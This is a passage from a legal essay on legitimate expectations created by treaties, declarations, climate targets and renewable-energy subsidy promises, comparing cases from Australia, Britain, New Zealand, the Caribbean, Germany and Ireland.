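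McHugh and Gummow also objected on constitutional grounds. Australian law does not oblige officials to consider an unincorporated treaty, yet *Teoh* seemed to require this as a matter of fair procedure. Parliament sets the criteria for using a statutory power, and they thought that ministers' actions in foreign affairs did not justify judges adding to those criteria. The objection is serious but slightly overstated, since an official who gave the family a hearing could still make a decision contrary to the treaty.

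By 2015 the High Court of Australia had largely abandoned the phrase "legitimate expectation". *Minister for Immigration and Border Protection v WZARH & Anor* (2015) concerned a Tamil asylum seeker from Sri Lanka. A reviewer interviewed him and said she would make the recommendation on his claim. She then became unavailable, and a second reviewer took over without telling him, listened to the interview recording, and disbelieved him. The Federal Court ruled for him, and two judges relied partly on his legitimate expectation that the person who interviewed him would finish the review.

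The High Court also ruled for him, but because the process was unfair. *Against Legitimate Expectations* (2015), from Administrative Law Matters, reports that three judges called recourse to legitimate expectation "unnecessary and unhelpful". Gageler, by then a judge, and Justice Gordon warned that it could distract from what a reasonable official ought fairly to have done. Moss (2015), in *Refashioning ‘legitimate expectations’ in Australian administrative law*, points out that these remarks were not strictly necessary to the decision, and that an official's conduct can still affect what fairness requires. The court had already called the phrase "an unfortunate expression which should be disregarded" in 2012.

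Australian judges have never formally overruled *Teoh*, but little of its reasoning is left. Officials must now act fairly towards anyone their decision affects, so claimants no longer need an expectation to get a hearing. A treaty might still help to show what the hearing should cover, but ratification alone now seems a weak reason to require a hearing.

### Britain and New Zealand

English judges briefly gave treaty-based expectations more protection than Australian judges, who protected them only procedurally. The High Court of Justice's *R v. Secretary of State for the Home Department, Ex parte Ahmed* (1998), usually called *Ahmed and Patel*, concerned two men who had applied to stay in the UK because of their marriages. In a passage quoted in the case summary *Regina v Secretary of State for Home Department ex parte Mohammed Hussain*, Lord Woolf accepted that entering a treaty could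 create an expectation "on which the public in general are entitled to rely". He thought this expectation could give rise to a right to relief as well as further duties of fairness.

Lord Woolf also made his principle subject to any indications to the contrary. The two men lost because the Home Secretary had given one by publishing his own policy on removing people with families in the UK, and the Court of Appeal held that a treaty could not create an expectation beyond that policy. Governments have policies on most decisions of this kind, so the exception leaves few cases where the principle applies. Teoh would have lost under the exception because his application fell under the character policy, which McHugh had relied on in his dissent.

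More recent British authority is even less favourable to claims based on treaties. The claimants in *SC* (2021) challenged the two-child limit on child tax credit, relying partly on the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The UK Supreme Court held that domestic courts cannot decide whether the UK has breached its obligations under an unincorporated treaty. This is a problem for the argument in *Teoh*, because a judge usually has to interpret a treaty before deciding whether an official has departed from it.

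New Zealand's Court of Appeal had considered a similar problem shortly before the Australian judges. In *Tavita* (1994), a Samoan man who had overstayed his permit faced removal from the country where his young daughter had been born. The government claimed that officials could ignore the convention and another human rights treaty that New Zealand had ratified. The court put the removal on hold so that officials could reconsider the case. It did not have to rule on the government's claim, but called it an "unattractive argument" because it implied that New Zealand's adherence to the treaties was partly "window-dressing". Toohey quoted this remark in *Teoh*. It is a strong moral criticism of the government, but it does not explain which legal rule would require officials to consider the treaties.

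### The Caribbean death-penalty cases

A hearing about a treaty could be nearly worthless to prisoners on death row in the Caribbean. Several states there had accepted that condemned prisoners could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The commission could recommend changing their sentences, but its proceedings were slow. In 1993 the Privy Council held that executing a prisoner more than five years after sentence would generally be inhuman, which gave governments a reason not to wait for the commission.

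In *Thomas v Baptiste* (1999), Trinidad and Tobago had set time limits for petitions to international human rights bodies and planned to execute two men whose cases were still pending. The Privy Council stopped the executions by three to two. The majority read the constitution's guarantee of due process of law as including the chance to finish an international process that the government had opened to the men. It did not rely on legitimate expectation. Lord Millett thought that an expectation founded on an unincorporated treaty could not give substantive protection by itself, because a court would then be enforcing the treaty indirectly. By publishing the time limits, the government had also given notice that it would not wait indefinitely.

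A claim of legitimate expectation succeeded in *Attorney General of Barbados v Joseph and Boyce* (2006), in the Caribbean Court of Justice, which had recently replaced the Privy Council as Barbados's highest court. Two men sentenced to death for murder had petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, and the government wanted to execute them before the commission had finished. The leading judgment held that they had a legitimate expectation that the state would give them a reasonable time to complete the process. The court left in place an earlier decision to reduce their sentences to life imprisonment.

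The protection was substantive because the government had to wait for the prisoners to finish their petitions, whatever it might have said at a hearing. The judges saw that the procedural protection in *Teoh* would have been of little use to men facing execution. Besides the ratified treaty, they could rely on Barbadian ministers' statements that they would comply with it and on the government's practice of letting condemned prisoners finish their petitions. Those facts would support an ordinary claim based on representations and practice. The treaty set out the process, but the government's later conduct gave the prisoners a better reason to expect that they could complete it.

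### Climate treaties

The Paris Agreement is an unincorporated treaty in the UK, and the Supreme Court's Heathrow judgment had indicated that ratification alone would not make it government policy. *Friends of the Earth v UK Export Finance* (2023) concerned a 2020 decision by UK Export Finance, the government agency that supports British exporters, to provide up to $1.15 billion for a liquefied natural gas project in Mozambique. The agency had considered the Paris Agreement and concluded that the support was consistent with it. Rather than rely on ratification, the charity argued that this conclusion was wrong in law, partly because officials had not properly estimated the emissions from burning the gas.

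The two judges who first heard the claim disagreed, and it failed. The Court of Appeal then unanimously rejected the charity's appeal. It held that the agreement created no obligations in domestic law, and that ministers who chose to take it into account needed only a tenable view of what it meant, so the court did not have to decide whether that view was correct. This restraint is understandable because climate finance involves broad judgments about development and energy, but it lets a government say that a project complies with a treaty without having to prove it.

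Nobody had to claim a legitimate expectation to bring this case. If someone had, it is hard to see whom the government would have had to hear. Teoh's children were the obvious people to consult about their father's deportation, but almost anyone could say that a gas project affects them through the climate. The agreement aims, among other things, to make finance flows consistent with low emissions, but it does not specify how officials should treat an individual applicant.

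A government can also leave a treaty. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for richer countries. Daniel Turp, a law professor and former member of Parliament, asked the Federal Court to declare the withdrawal unlawful. His case looked stronger than most because Parliament had passed an Act in 2007 requiring ministers to plan for compliance with the protocol. He argued that the government had violated that Act, the rule of law and the separation of powers.

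In *Turp v Canada* (2012), Justice Noël held that the government could withdraw from a treaty under its prerogative over foreign affairs, and that the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act, which Parliament had by then repealed, had not removed this power. In *Miller* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the government needed Parliament's authorisation to begin leaving the European Union, but only because withdrawal would end rights that an Act had made part of domestic law. An unincorporated treaty creates no such rights, so an expectation based on its ratification can hardly survive the government's withdrawal from it.

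### From a ratified treaty to a signed declaration

Claimants who rely on a non-binding declaration have a harder task, but the declaration's lack of legal force does not fully explain why. The convention had no force in Australian law either, and Mason and Deane said that legitimate expectations are not the same as rules of law. People could in principle learn more about what officials will do from a clear declaration than from a vague treaty.

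McHugh's objection that a government is speaking only to other states may be less convincing for a declaration than for a ratified treaty. Leaders usually publicise a declaration to voters at home, whereas ratification can be a formality that few people notice.

The first premise is weaker, however. A state that ratifies a treaty undertakes to do what it requires, whereas states that sign a declaration often say only that they share an aim or intend to cooperate. Even when a declaration's wording is firm, its signatories have chosen a form that leaves them free to change their minds. That choice also weakens the third premise, because it continually signals that people should not count on compliance. It answers Hill's objection to the Australian disclaimers too, because states make the choice when they agree the text.

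The duty to hear people is just as difficult to apply, because it requires a decision about a particular person, and most declarations concern national policy or cooperation between governments. A claimant would do better to rely on something the government later did at home. For example, if a minister announced that a department would apply the declaration when deciding licence applications, an applicant could rely on that announcement, as the offender did in *Haoucher*, without having to show that the government had promised anything by signing the declaration.

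## Climate targets set by cabinets and by statute

Climate targets are a good test of how much a pledge's legal form matters, because governments have set very similar targets by cabinet decision and by statute. In December 2014, Germany's cabinet set a target for 2020, and in November 2019 its parliament passed an Act with a target for 2030. Environmental campaigners sued over both targets but won only in the litigation over the Act.

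### The German cabinet's target for 2020

The cabinet's target was to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2020. The government first adopted it in 2007 and renewed it in 2014 in its Action Programme Climate Protection 2020. Annual emissions would have to fall from about 1,250 million to 750 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. By 2018 the government expected a cut of only 32%, and in May 2019 it forecast 33.4%.

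Three families of organic farmers and Greenpeace's German association sued in October 2018. One family, whose farming business on the North Sea island of Pellworm dated from 1703, had lost crops to heat and heavy rain. The plaintiffs wanted the court to order enough new measures to meet the 40% target on time. They also wanted the government to make up for about 650 million tonnes that they said Germany had already emitted above the target.

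The government replied that no court could hear the case, because the programme was a political plan that came before any legislation. The Administrative Court of Berlin (2019) disagreed, because the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees access to the courts against acts of public authority. The judges thought they could respect the government's political role by giving it wide discretion. In England, by contrast, the Martins had lost their tax case partly because the High Court thought judges should not decide the dispute.

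The farmers lost on standing instead. A claimant in a German administrative court must show that the state may have violated one of their own rights. This requires a legal rule that protects an identifiable group of people as well as the general public. The judges held that the cabinet decision was not such a rule. It bound ministers as part of the government's internal law but had no "external effect", meaning it created no rights for anyone outside the government.

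The judges relied heavily on how the government had made and presented the programme. A clean air plan or a land-use plan rests on a statute, which helps to show whether the plan is binding, but the action programme had no statute behind it. The environment ministry had published it as a colourful brochure, with photographs and a minister's foreword, and had written the target in the first person plural. The judges thought this suited a political declaration of intent but would be extremely unusual in a legal rule. The target was as precise as any promise in the English cases, since anyone could check whether emissions had fallen by 40%, but this did not help the farmers because the government had chosen a form that gave them no rights.

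Under German constitutional law, parliament must itself decide the essential questions about fundamental rights. The plaintiffs argued that because parliament had set no climate targets by statute, the cabinet's target had acquired constitutional significance and only parliament could change it. The judges answered that a government measure that usurps parliament's role is unconstitutional and does not gain a higher rank. This is surely right, since otherwise a cabinet could entrench its own policies by failing to introduce a bill.

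### Self-binding and protection of trust

German law has two doctrines that serve many of the same purposes as legitimate expectations, *Selbstbindung der Verwaltung* (the self-binding of the administration) and *Vertrauensschutz* (the protection of trust). The plaintiffs relied on both, according to the German text of the judgment from the Verwaltungsgericht Berlin (2019).

Self-binding is based on the right to equal treatment in Article 3 of the Basic Law. If a ministry tells its officials in an internal instruction which farms should receive a grant, a farmer cannot enforce that instruction directly. But once officials have paid other farmers in line with it, they must treat the next comparable applicant in the same way. The instruction therefore affects people outside the ministry only indirectly, and only as far as officials have followed it.

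In English law, the student in *Mandalia* had a similar right to consistent treatment, but he could rely on the Home Office's instructions without proving how officials had treated other students. In the German case, ministers had based many measures on the 2020 target, but the judges found no administrative practice directly towards citizens, so the farmers had none to rely on. A national emissions total covers the whole country, so officials can hardly grant it to one person and refuse it to another.

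Protection of trust helps people who have arranged their finances around the existing law and lose out when it changes. The judges cited the Federal Constitutional Court's 2016 judgment on Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power, which dealt with investments of this kind. The farmers did not claim to have invested anything because of the climate target. On this point German law is stricter than English law, which increasingly treats reliance as helpful but not essential.

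Even a more generous rule on reliance would have fitted the farmers' complaint badly. Coughlan and the maxi-taxi owners were worse off because they had trusted a promise. The farmers needed the government to meet its target whether or not they had ever believed it would, because their losses came from the changing climate and would have been the same if the cabinet had never set a target.

Their argument about coal was better. The government had cited the 2020 target when it introduced a law that restricted operators' rights by shutting down some power stations that burned lignite, or brown coal. The plaintiffs said that a target important enough to justify this must have legal effects outside the government. The judges replied that Article 20a of the Basic Law, which requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, was enough to justify the closures. This answers the legal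 point, but a government that has used a target against power companies will probably find it hard to convince farmers that the target is only a political aim.

### Dropping the target

The judges' second reason for dismissing the claim was that the cabinet had already changed the target. One cabinet decision can amend or repeal another. On 9 October 2019, about three weeks before the hearing, the cabinet approved a draft climate Act with an annex listing permitted emissions by economic sector and year. The judges added up the sectors and got 813 million tonnes for 2020 and 756 million for 2022. Both totals were above 750 million, so the judges concluded that the government had postponed the 40% target to 2023. They observed that the government had "not exactly been proactive" in telling anyone.

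The Privy Council held in *Paponette* that, under English law, an authority must take its promise into account before breaking it. The German cabinet had dropped a 40% emissions reduction target that it had pursued for more than a decade, and the judges could establish this only by doing the calculations themselves. When they asked when Germany would reach 40%, the government said it could not give a date. The plaintiffs argued that a sudden change required at least a comprehensible explanation. Under the judges' reasoning, the government had no such duty, because a decision with no effect outside the government gave outsiders no right to an explanation. Germany did cut its emissions by slightly more than 40% in 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

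### Rights claims and ambitious targets

The farmers also relied on their constitutional rights to health and property. The state must protect these rights against harm from private polluters, but it has broad discretion over how to do so. Courts intervene if its measures are entirely unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if protection clearly falls below the constitutional minimum. The farmers therefore had to show that a 40% cut by 2020 was that minimum.

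According to the Administrative Court of Berlin, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific advisory body, had recommended that developed countries as a group cut emissions by between 10% and 40% by 2020. Germany's 40% target was at the top of that range. Even the 32% cut it was expected to achieve was more than the 25% that Dutch courts had ordered in *Urgenda*, a case decided on the state's duty of care and on human rights. The plaintiffs calculated Germany's fair share of the remaining global carbon budget, but the judges thought that how to divide that budget was a question of justice and political negotiation.

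The pledge's ambition therefore counted against the people trying to enforce it. A rights claim can hold a government to a legal minimum even if it has promised nothing, but a government with an ambitious target may miss it by a long way and still exceed that minimum.

A binding EU decision did not help the plaintiffs either. It required Germany to cut emissions by 14% between 2005 and 2020 in sectors outside the EU's emissions trading system. But it also let a country cover part of a shortfall by acquiring other countries' unused allocations, so the judges found no unconditional duty to make the cuts in Germany.

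### The 2030 target in the German Act

The Federal Climate Protection Act of December 2019 originally required Germany to cut emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. Parliament raised the target to 65% after the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the Act left too much of the burden until after 2030. The Act also requires the government to adopt a climate programme setting out how it will meet the targets. The government forecast that the measures in the programme it adopted on 4 October 2023 would save 900 million tonnes by 2030, but it needed to save 1,100 million. An environmental association sued to make the government close the gap.

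It won in a regional court in May 2024, and again on the government's appeal to the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht). That court's judgment of 29 January 2026, *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023*, held that the 2030 target was binding and that the programme had to contain every measure required to reach it. Measures that reduced emissions but together fell short of the target were not enough, and the government could not fill the gap by pointing to efforts that the federal states, companies or citizens might make.

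The judges relied partly on wording. Under the Act emissions "are reduced", whereas in the 2014 brochure the government had described what it wanted to do. They also cited the official explanation of the bill, according to which the Act would turn targets set only by cabinet decision into statutory targets that bound the federal government. Parliament had intended this to give businesses and others enough certainty to plan and invest. The two German cases therefore had different results largely because parliament had intended the statutory targets to be binding.

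The Act also changed who could sue. It provides that its annual emission limits create no enforceable rights for individuals, so it would probably not have helped the farmers on Pellworm. Recognised environmental associations, however, can sue over breaches of environmental law without claiming a right of their own. Parliament had put climate programmes on the list of plans that may require an environmental assessment, which opened them to such claims. Greenpeace had failed in 2019 because it lacked official recognition and because associations could not challenge a cabinet target.

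The judges cited the Paris Agreement as a supporting point, to show that Germany's targets also served EU law, which requires states to let associations enforce its environmental rules. The Agreement is part of EU law and binds member states because the EU is a party to it, whereas in the UK it is an unincorporated treaty. Nobody argued that signing it had created an expectation.

The judges ruled that the government had to achieve the result, but that the association had no right to any particular measure. They compared the government to a debtor who owes an outcome and may choose how to produce it. The government could replace measures and update its forecasts, provided that the programme as a whole would reach the 65% target.

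A statute also lasts only as long as parliament supports it. The regional court had ordered the government to meet separate limits for energy, transport and other sectors. Under an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2024, the total across all sectors mattered instead. Both sides accepted that this ended that part of the case, and the federal judges declared the earlier order on it ineffective, so the government did not have to win its appeal on that point.

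Enforcement could also be slow. If the government closed the gap on paper with unrealistic forecasts, the association would have to bring a new case. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht also noted that the government had to adopt its next programme by 25 March 2026, but that the Act imposed no penalty for missing this deadline.

### The UK's reversals on cars and boilers

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 limits emissions through five-year carbon budgets. Section 13 requires ministers to prepare proposals and policies that will enable the country to meet these budgets, and section 14 requires them to report the policies to Parliament. In March 2023 the government published a Carbon Budget Delivery Plan, after Friends of the Earth successfully challenged an earlier plan for lack of detail.

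On 20 September 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that he was dropping or delaying several of its policies. They included ending the sale of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030, phasing out new gas boilers by 2035, and requiring better energy ratings in rented homes. Chris Packham, a television presenter and environmental campaigner, applied for judicial review. His solicitors set out his grounds in Leigh Day's *Chris Packham commences legal challenge against UK Government for abandoning green policies* (2023):

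- Section 13 imposed a continuing duty, so ministers must always have current policies capable of meeting the carbon budgets.
- Ministers had failed to consider matters listed in the Act, such as the risk of missing the budgets.
- They had not consulted on the changes, and had ignored consultations already under way on rented homes and on heating in homes without mains gas.
- They had relied on false information, for example that Britain had done so well on earlier targets that it no longer needed some of the measures.
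- They had not told the public their reasons.

The complaint about consultation came closest to a legitimate expectation. Packham would have struggled to argue that the government had promised him the policies themselves. They applied to the whole country, and the Prime Minister had changed them on political grounds, so a court would probably have left the decision to him, as in *Finucane*. Under section 13, Packham could more easily challenge whether the remaining policies would still meet the carbon budgets. The March plan left little room for cuts because, even if delivered in full, it would have achieved only 97% of the savings required by the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037.

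Packham got permission to proceed with his claim in March 2024, and Friends of the Earth won a separate case against the delivery plan that May. The government that took office in July settled with Packham in October, shortly before the hearing, so no judge decided his claim. Leigh Day's *Government concedes abandonment of green policies was unlawful following legal challenges* (2024) reports that the government accepted it had breached section 13. Ministers had too little information to conclude that the plan, which had a 10% shortfall in quantified savings, would enable Britain to meet its carbon budgets. The government agreed to reconsider the abandoned policies by May 2025, when it revised the plan.

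The statutory duty therefore secured the concession, but a concession is weaker evidence than a judgment. The new government had campaigned to restore the 2030 date for cars, so it lost little by admitting that its predecessor had acted unlawfully. It promised to reconsider the policies but not to bring them all back. A government that wanted to defend similar cuts could still dispute Packham's central argument, that ministers must have an adequate set of policies at all times, not only when they report to Parliament.

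### New Zealand's cancelled policies

New Zealand's Climate Change Response Act 2002 gives claimants more grounds for a challenge because it regulates how a government may change its emissions reduction plan. The climate minister must ensure that the country meets its emissions budgets and publish a plan with "policies and strategies" for doing so. According to Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *We’re suing the Climate Minister over the government’s emissions reduction plan*, the minister must also consult the public on any change that is more than minor or technical, following the same process as for a new plan.

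After the 2023 election, a new coalition government discontinued 35 actions and projects from the first plan, including the Clean Car Discount and a fund that helped industry reduce its emissions. Two campaign groups, Lawyers for Climate Action and the Environmental Law Initiative, sued the climate minister, Simon Watts. They argued that the government had consulted only after cancelling the policies and treated the consultation as a formality.

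The High Court in Wellington heard the case over three days in March 2026. The government's barrister, Polly Higbee, argued that a new government is not bound by its predecessor's decisions. *Govt process to change climate plan ‘fundamentally flawed’, says judge* (Smellie, 2026) reports that Justice Boldt replied that the Act required a new government to put its ideas to the public before settling on them and to listen with an open mind. If it still preferred those policies afterwards, he said, "go for your life". But it should not "barrel in" and do everything in its first 100 days just because it had promised to.

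During argument, Boldt said the claimants had a very strong case on this point and called the government's process as fundamentally flawed as any he had seen, though he was not giving a ruling. His remarks answer the usual objection about binding later governments well, because the statute restricted only how the new ministers reached their conclusion. A promise to voters did not excuse them from following the process, since parliament could have changed the Act if the new majority found it too slow.

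Because their duty to consult was statutory, New Zealand's ministers also could not avoid it by making up their minds early, as Grant Shapps did in the Jet Zero case.

The claimants went further in challenging the second plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, and wanted the court to quash it. In Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *Legal Challenge to Emissions Reduction Plan Starts Today*, they put the chances of meeting the budget at only slightly better than even. They said that about 95% of the expected reductions came from assumptions in the government's baseline model and only about 5% from policies in the plan. If emissions were too high, the government intended to respond with "adaptive management". A draft by officials said only that the cabinet would develop a proportionate response. When the claimants' barrister, James Every-Palmer, called this "just words", Boldt told him that he need say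 no more.

Smellie recounts that the claimants made an argument based on the Paris Agreement, but the judge was not convinced that the case had any link to it, because the relevant legislation did not refer to it. The claimants had more success when they relied on duties set out in statute.

The first plan's period ended in December 2025, three months before the hearing, so even a complete win on that plan would have come too late to restore the policies. The claimants sought only declarations about it, which could still clarify how future governments may change a plan.

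### How certain an Irish plan must be

A statutory duty to have a plan does not settle how detailed the plan must be. Ireland's Supreme Court quashed a government climate plan in 2020 because it was too vague to meet the requirements of a 2015 Act. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to a later plan. The challengers had argued that the plan was not detailed or certain enough to meet Ireland's binding emissions targets, according to Carbon Pulse's *Ireland court rejects climate plan challenge, backs flexible approach to decarbonisation roadmap* (2026). The Supreme Court was due to hear the case in December 2026.

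Like the German association's case, the challenge depended on a statutory duty, but the association's complaint was easier to prove. The German government's own forecasts showed that its measures were 200 million tonnes short of the target, so judges did not have to decide how confident a government must be that its plan will work. When a government's forecasts show that the target will be met, a claimant has to challenge the assumptions behind them. In Germany, judges check only whether the method was sound, the assumptions realistic and the result convincingly explained.

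### Whether plans are worthless if ministers can drop them

Packham objected that a plan is worthless if ministers can abandon its main policies whenever they like, because it would be accurate for only one day every five years. His point is strongest where the law requires ministers only to publish a plan. They could then include unpopular measures to make the figures add up, present the plan to Parliament, and drop the measures a few months later. Parliament would have no reliable way to judge whether the country was on course.

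Governments can fairly reply that a plan covering ten or fifteen years has to change as technologies become cheaper, some subsidies fail, and voters elect governments with different priorities. If courts held ministers to every measure in the first version, ministers would have to continue with policies that no longer made sense, and would probably put as little as possible into the next plan.

The German judgment of 2026 largely reconciles these arguments by treating the target and the measures differently. The government can drop any measure, but must then make up the lost emissions cuts elsewhere. The plan remains useful because its measures must still add up to the target. Packham's reading of section 13 would have a similar effect in Britain. New Zealand's Act also requires the government to consult the public before it replaces a measure. Governments can still adapt their plans under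 these rules, so the need for flexibility is a poor reason to let ministers cancel measures without replacing them.

The weakness of this solution is that it encourages governments to replace firm policies with optimistic forecasts. An assumption that drivers will switch to electric cars anyway is much harder to check than a ban on new petrol cars from a fixed date. If the New Zealand claimants are right about the baseline model, a plan can reach its target on paper with very few policies. Judges who defer to official forecasts will catch little of this, so scrutiny depends largely on expert bodies with access to the modelling. In the German case, the regional court relied on the government's own Council of Experts on Climate Change when it found some of the assumptions unrealistic.

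A duty to keep total emissions within a carbon budget also does little for people who relied on one of the measures for meeting it. If the government dropped the 2030 deadline and saved the same emissions by insulating homes, the country would still be on course to meet its budget. The duty would not help a carmaker that had rebuilt its factory for the deadline, and the carmaker would need a separate claim.

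## Renewable energy subsidies and investors' expectations

Firms that build wind and solar farms can often prove they relied on a government pledge better than other claimants can. They spend most of their money before they sell any electricity, and they decide whether to build based partly on how long the government says a subsidy will last. If ministers end it early, a firm can show from its accounts what it spent and lost. Even so, English judges have usually ruled for the government. Investors have done better when they could rely on a statute, a property right or an investment treaty.

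### The early closure of the Renewables Obligation

From 2002 the Renewables Obligation was the UK government's main subsidy for large renewable power stations. The energy regulator, Ofgem, accredited each station and gave it certificates for the electricity it generated. Electricity suppliers had to hand in a set number of certificates each year or pay a penalty, so they bought them from the stations and passed the cost on to customers. Any station that met the conditions could join, so the government could not easily predict the scheme's cost.

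In December 2010 the Department of Energy and Climate Change proposed to replace the scheme gradually with long-term contracts. To reduce the risk of disruption for developers, it proposed to keep the scheme open to new stations until 31 March 2017. Ministers and officials repeated the date in a White Paper in July 2011, in later consultations and in the House of Lords in November 2013. But on 13 May 2014 the department proposed to close the scheme to new solar farms above 5 megawatts on 1 April 2015, two years early. It had expected about 900 megawatts of large-scale solar by March 2017, and now thought there could be 3,200 by March 2015.

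Four solar companies sued. In the High Court's *Solar Century Holdings Ltd & Ors v Secretary of State* (2014), they argued that:

- Parliament had given ministers a new power to close the scheme in 2013 on the understanding that it would run until 2017, so ministers could not use the power to close it sooner.
- The government had given an assurance about the date while Parliament was considering that power, and was bound by it.
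- The repeated statements about 2017 had created a legitimate expectation.
- The transitional arrangements were retrospective and unfair, because a developer could qualify only by having met certain conditions by 13 May 2014, the day the government announced the change.

Mr Justice Green rejected all four arguments. He found that ministers had asked for the new power for two technical reasons. They doubted whether the old one let them close the scheme to all new stations, and whether it covered Scotland. Their statements to Parliament about 2017 described their policy at the time and were not an assurance that it would never change.

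Green accepted that the government had clearly and repeatedly said the scheme would stay open until 2017. Most of these statements mentioned no qualification, but the legitimate expectation claim failed because of the Levy Control Framework, a Treasury document of March 2011 that capped what the department could spend on policies funded through electricity bills. If one policy cost too much, the department had to make savings. In December 2011 it published answers to common questions, saying it would consider adjusting any policy that was likely to exceed its budget. Green held that anyone seeking support "either knew, or must be taken to have known" that the scheme would continue only while it stayed within budget.

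The developers, who had already spent money on their projects, pointed out that the Treasury had also promised in the same framework to maintain support for "existing investments" where the government had said it would. Green read the phrase as covering only stations that Ofgem had accredited, and the Court of Appeal agreed in March 2016. *Solar Century v Secretary of State*, a commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG, quotes Lord Justice Floyd's view that an end date creates "no immutable presumption" that a policy will last until then. He thought it must have been apparent to everyone that the government would probably close the scheme early if solar power threatened the cap.

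The 2017 date therefore had little value as a guarantee. It held only while the scheme was affordable, but a government is most likely to close a subsidy early when too many people use it, and developers most need to plan for that situation. However, the Treasury had published the cap before the White Paper, and the White Paper contained a warning that developers under the existing scheme bore the risk of a change in support between their decision to invest and accreditation. A company about to spend millions of pounds could reasonably have been expected to read both documents.

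The decision is harder to defend as a general rule. *Gowling WLG* points out that people affected by a policy may now have to search other government statements for a proviso before relying on it. Unlike a solar company, a householder or small charity usually cannot pay lawyers to do this.

Green would have ruled for the government even if there had been an expectation. Officials estimated that without action the department would exceed its cap by about £40 million in 2016/17, and that keeping the scheme open would add £2 to £5 a year to the average household bill. Green did not think these sums trivial, especially for people on low incomes, and he gave great weight to the Treasury's control of public spending. He also noted that more money for solar farms meant less for other kinds of renewable energy.

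The department had also tried to limit the harm. It gave some unfinished projects an extra year to obtain accreditation. After consulting, it relaxed the conditions by dropping a requirement to have spent £100,000 per megawatt and accepting a planning application in place of planning consent. The government's barrister acknowledged that some developers would still lose substantial investments. But a future deadline would have set off a "gold rush" of new projects, which the department estimated would add at least £110 million a year to costs.

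Green thought the arrangements were slightly retrospective but fair. The Court of Appeal thought they were not retrospective at all, because they took away nothing a developer was already entitled to. CMS's *Early Closure of RO to Large-Scale Solar PV*, another law firm's account, quotes the judges as accepting that the change did "alter the rules of the game after investors had started playing it". The judges treated this as only one factor in deciding whether the minister had acted fairly.

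### Payments that a scheme has already fixed

Small solar producers had won a similar dispute two years before Green's judgment, on a different legal argument. Under the feed-in tariff scheme, which began in April 2010, electricity suppliers paid households, schools and small businesses for the electricity they generated. The rate depended on the year an installation became eligible, and then changed only with inflation for 25 years.

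Solar panels became cheaper much faster than the government had expected. The price of a typical household system fell from about £13,000 to £9,000, so the payments gave owners a much higher return than the roughly 5% ministers had intended. On 31 October 2011 the government proposed to cut the top rate from 43.3p to 21p per kilowatt-hour from the following April. It wanted the cut to apply to every installation that became eligible from 12 December 2011, 11 days before the consultation closed. A school that finished its panels in January would have received the higher rate until the end of March and the lower rate for the rest of the 25 years.

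In *Secretary of State v Friends of the Earth* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that the minister had no power to cut the rate for installations that were already eligible. Lord Justice Moses compared the payments to the fixed return on a government bond. Once an installation became eligible, its owner had a right to that year's rate, and the Energy Act 2008 did not authorise the minister to take that right away. Warning people in advance made no difference, because an announcement could not give the minister that power.

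The judges said that the case was not about legitimate expectation. The claimants had collected many government statements that existing installations would keep their rate, but Moses took only "some comfort" from them that ministers had understood the scheme as he did. The claimants did not have to prove a promise or show that breaking it was unfair, and the minister could not defend the cut by pointing to the budget. He could still reduce the rate for new installations, and did so from March 2012.

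The claimants in *Solar Century* had bought equipment or options on land, but they had no accredited stations, so they did not yet have a right under their scheme. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2018), a similar claim about the Renewable Heat Incentive, a subsidy for low-carbon heating, failed partly because the claimant had no vested right to support, as its plants were not yet accredited.

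Accreditation is a clear cutoff, but it comes very late for a project that takes years to build. In a sequel to the feed-in tariff case, the judges protected investors at a slightly earlier stage of a project. The government never carried out its proposal of October 2011, but solar businesses abandoned many installations because of it. Nineteen claimants sought about £195 million in damages under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions.

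In *Department for Energy and Climate Change v Breyer Group PLC* (2015), the Court of Appeal considered preliminary questions on assumed facts. It held that contracts a business had secured could count as its possessions, but contracts it hoped to win could not. One claimant, HomeSun, had 1,974 leases signed by both sides for systems it had not yet installed, and these could qualify. It had also sent 5,703 leases to potential customers, which the judge who first heard the case called "a hope and no more". He also held that a legitimate expectation was not a "trump card" that let claimants recover for business they had not yet secured.

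The judges rejected the government's argument that a proposal alone could not interfere with anyone's possessions. They had to assume that ministers had expected and intended businesses to act on the announcement immediately, and it had made new installations uneconomic. Under *Breyer*, investors may therefore be able to claim damages, which English law does not offer for a broken promise alone. But the claim depends on the contracts they signed with customers, so a campaigner who had only hoped for more solar power would have no comparable claim.

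### The test in EU law

EU law has its own principle of legitimate expectations, which national governments must respect when they carry out EU law. British investors hoped it would be more generous than the English doctrine. Infinis, a large producer of electricity from landfill gas and wind, invoked the EU principle after the government announced on 8 July 2015 that renewable electricity would lose its exemption from the climate change levy, a tax on business energy use. The government gave 24 days' notice. It expected the change to save about £4 billion over the Parliament, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal gives guidance on scope of EU law principle* (2016).

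Infinis argued that a careful business could not have foreseen this, particularly because the government had set its other renewable subsidies assuming the exemption would continue. It said it was entitled to expect reasonable notice and claimed compensation for not receiving it. The first judge, Mr Justice Jay, ruled against Infinis but thought that the EU judgments conflicted, because some seemed to require an express assurance while others seemed to apply a broader test of fairness.

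The Court of Appeal saw no conflict. UK Human Rights Blog's *Subsidy withdrawal from renewable energy entirely lawful* (2016) sets out the three conditions that a claimant must meet:

1. Authorised and reliable sources gave the claimant precise, unconditional and consistent assurances.
2. Those assurances were capable of creating a legitimate expectation in the person who received them.
3. The assurances complied with the applicable rules.

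Infinis had no assurance that the exemption would last or that the government would give notice before ending it. The judges added that a prudent business knows governments change taxes, sometimes immediately. *Brick Court Chambers* concludes that the EU test is essentially the same as the English one, which also requires a clear and unqualified promise.

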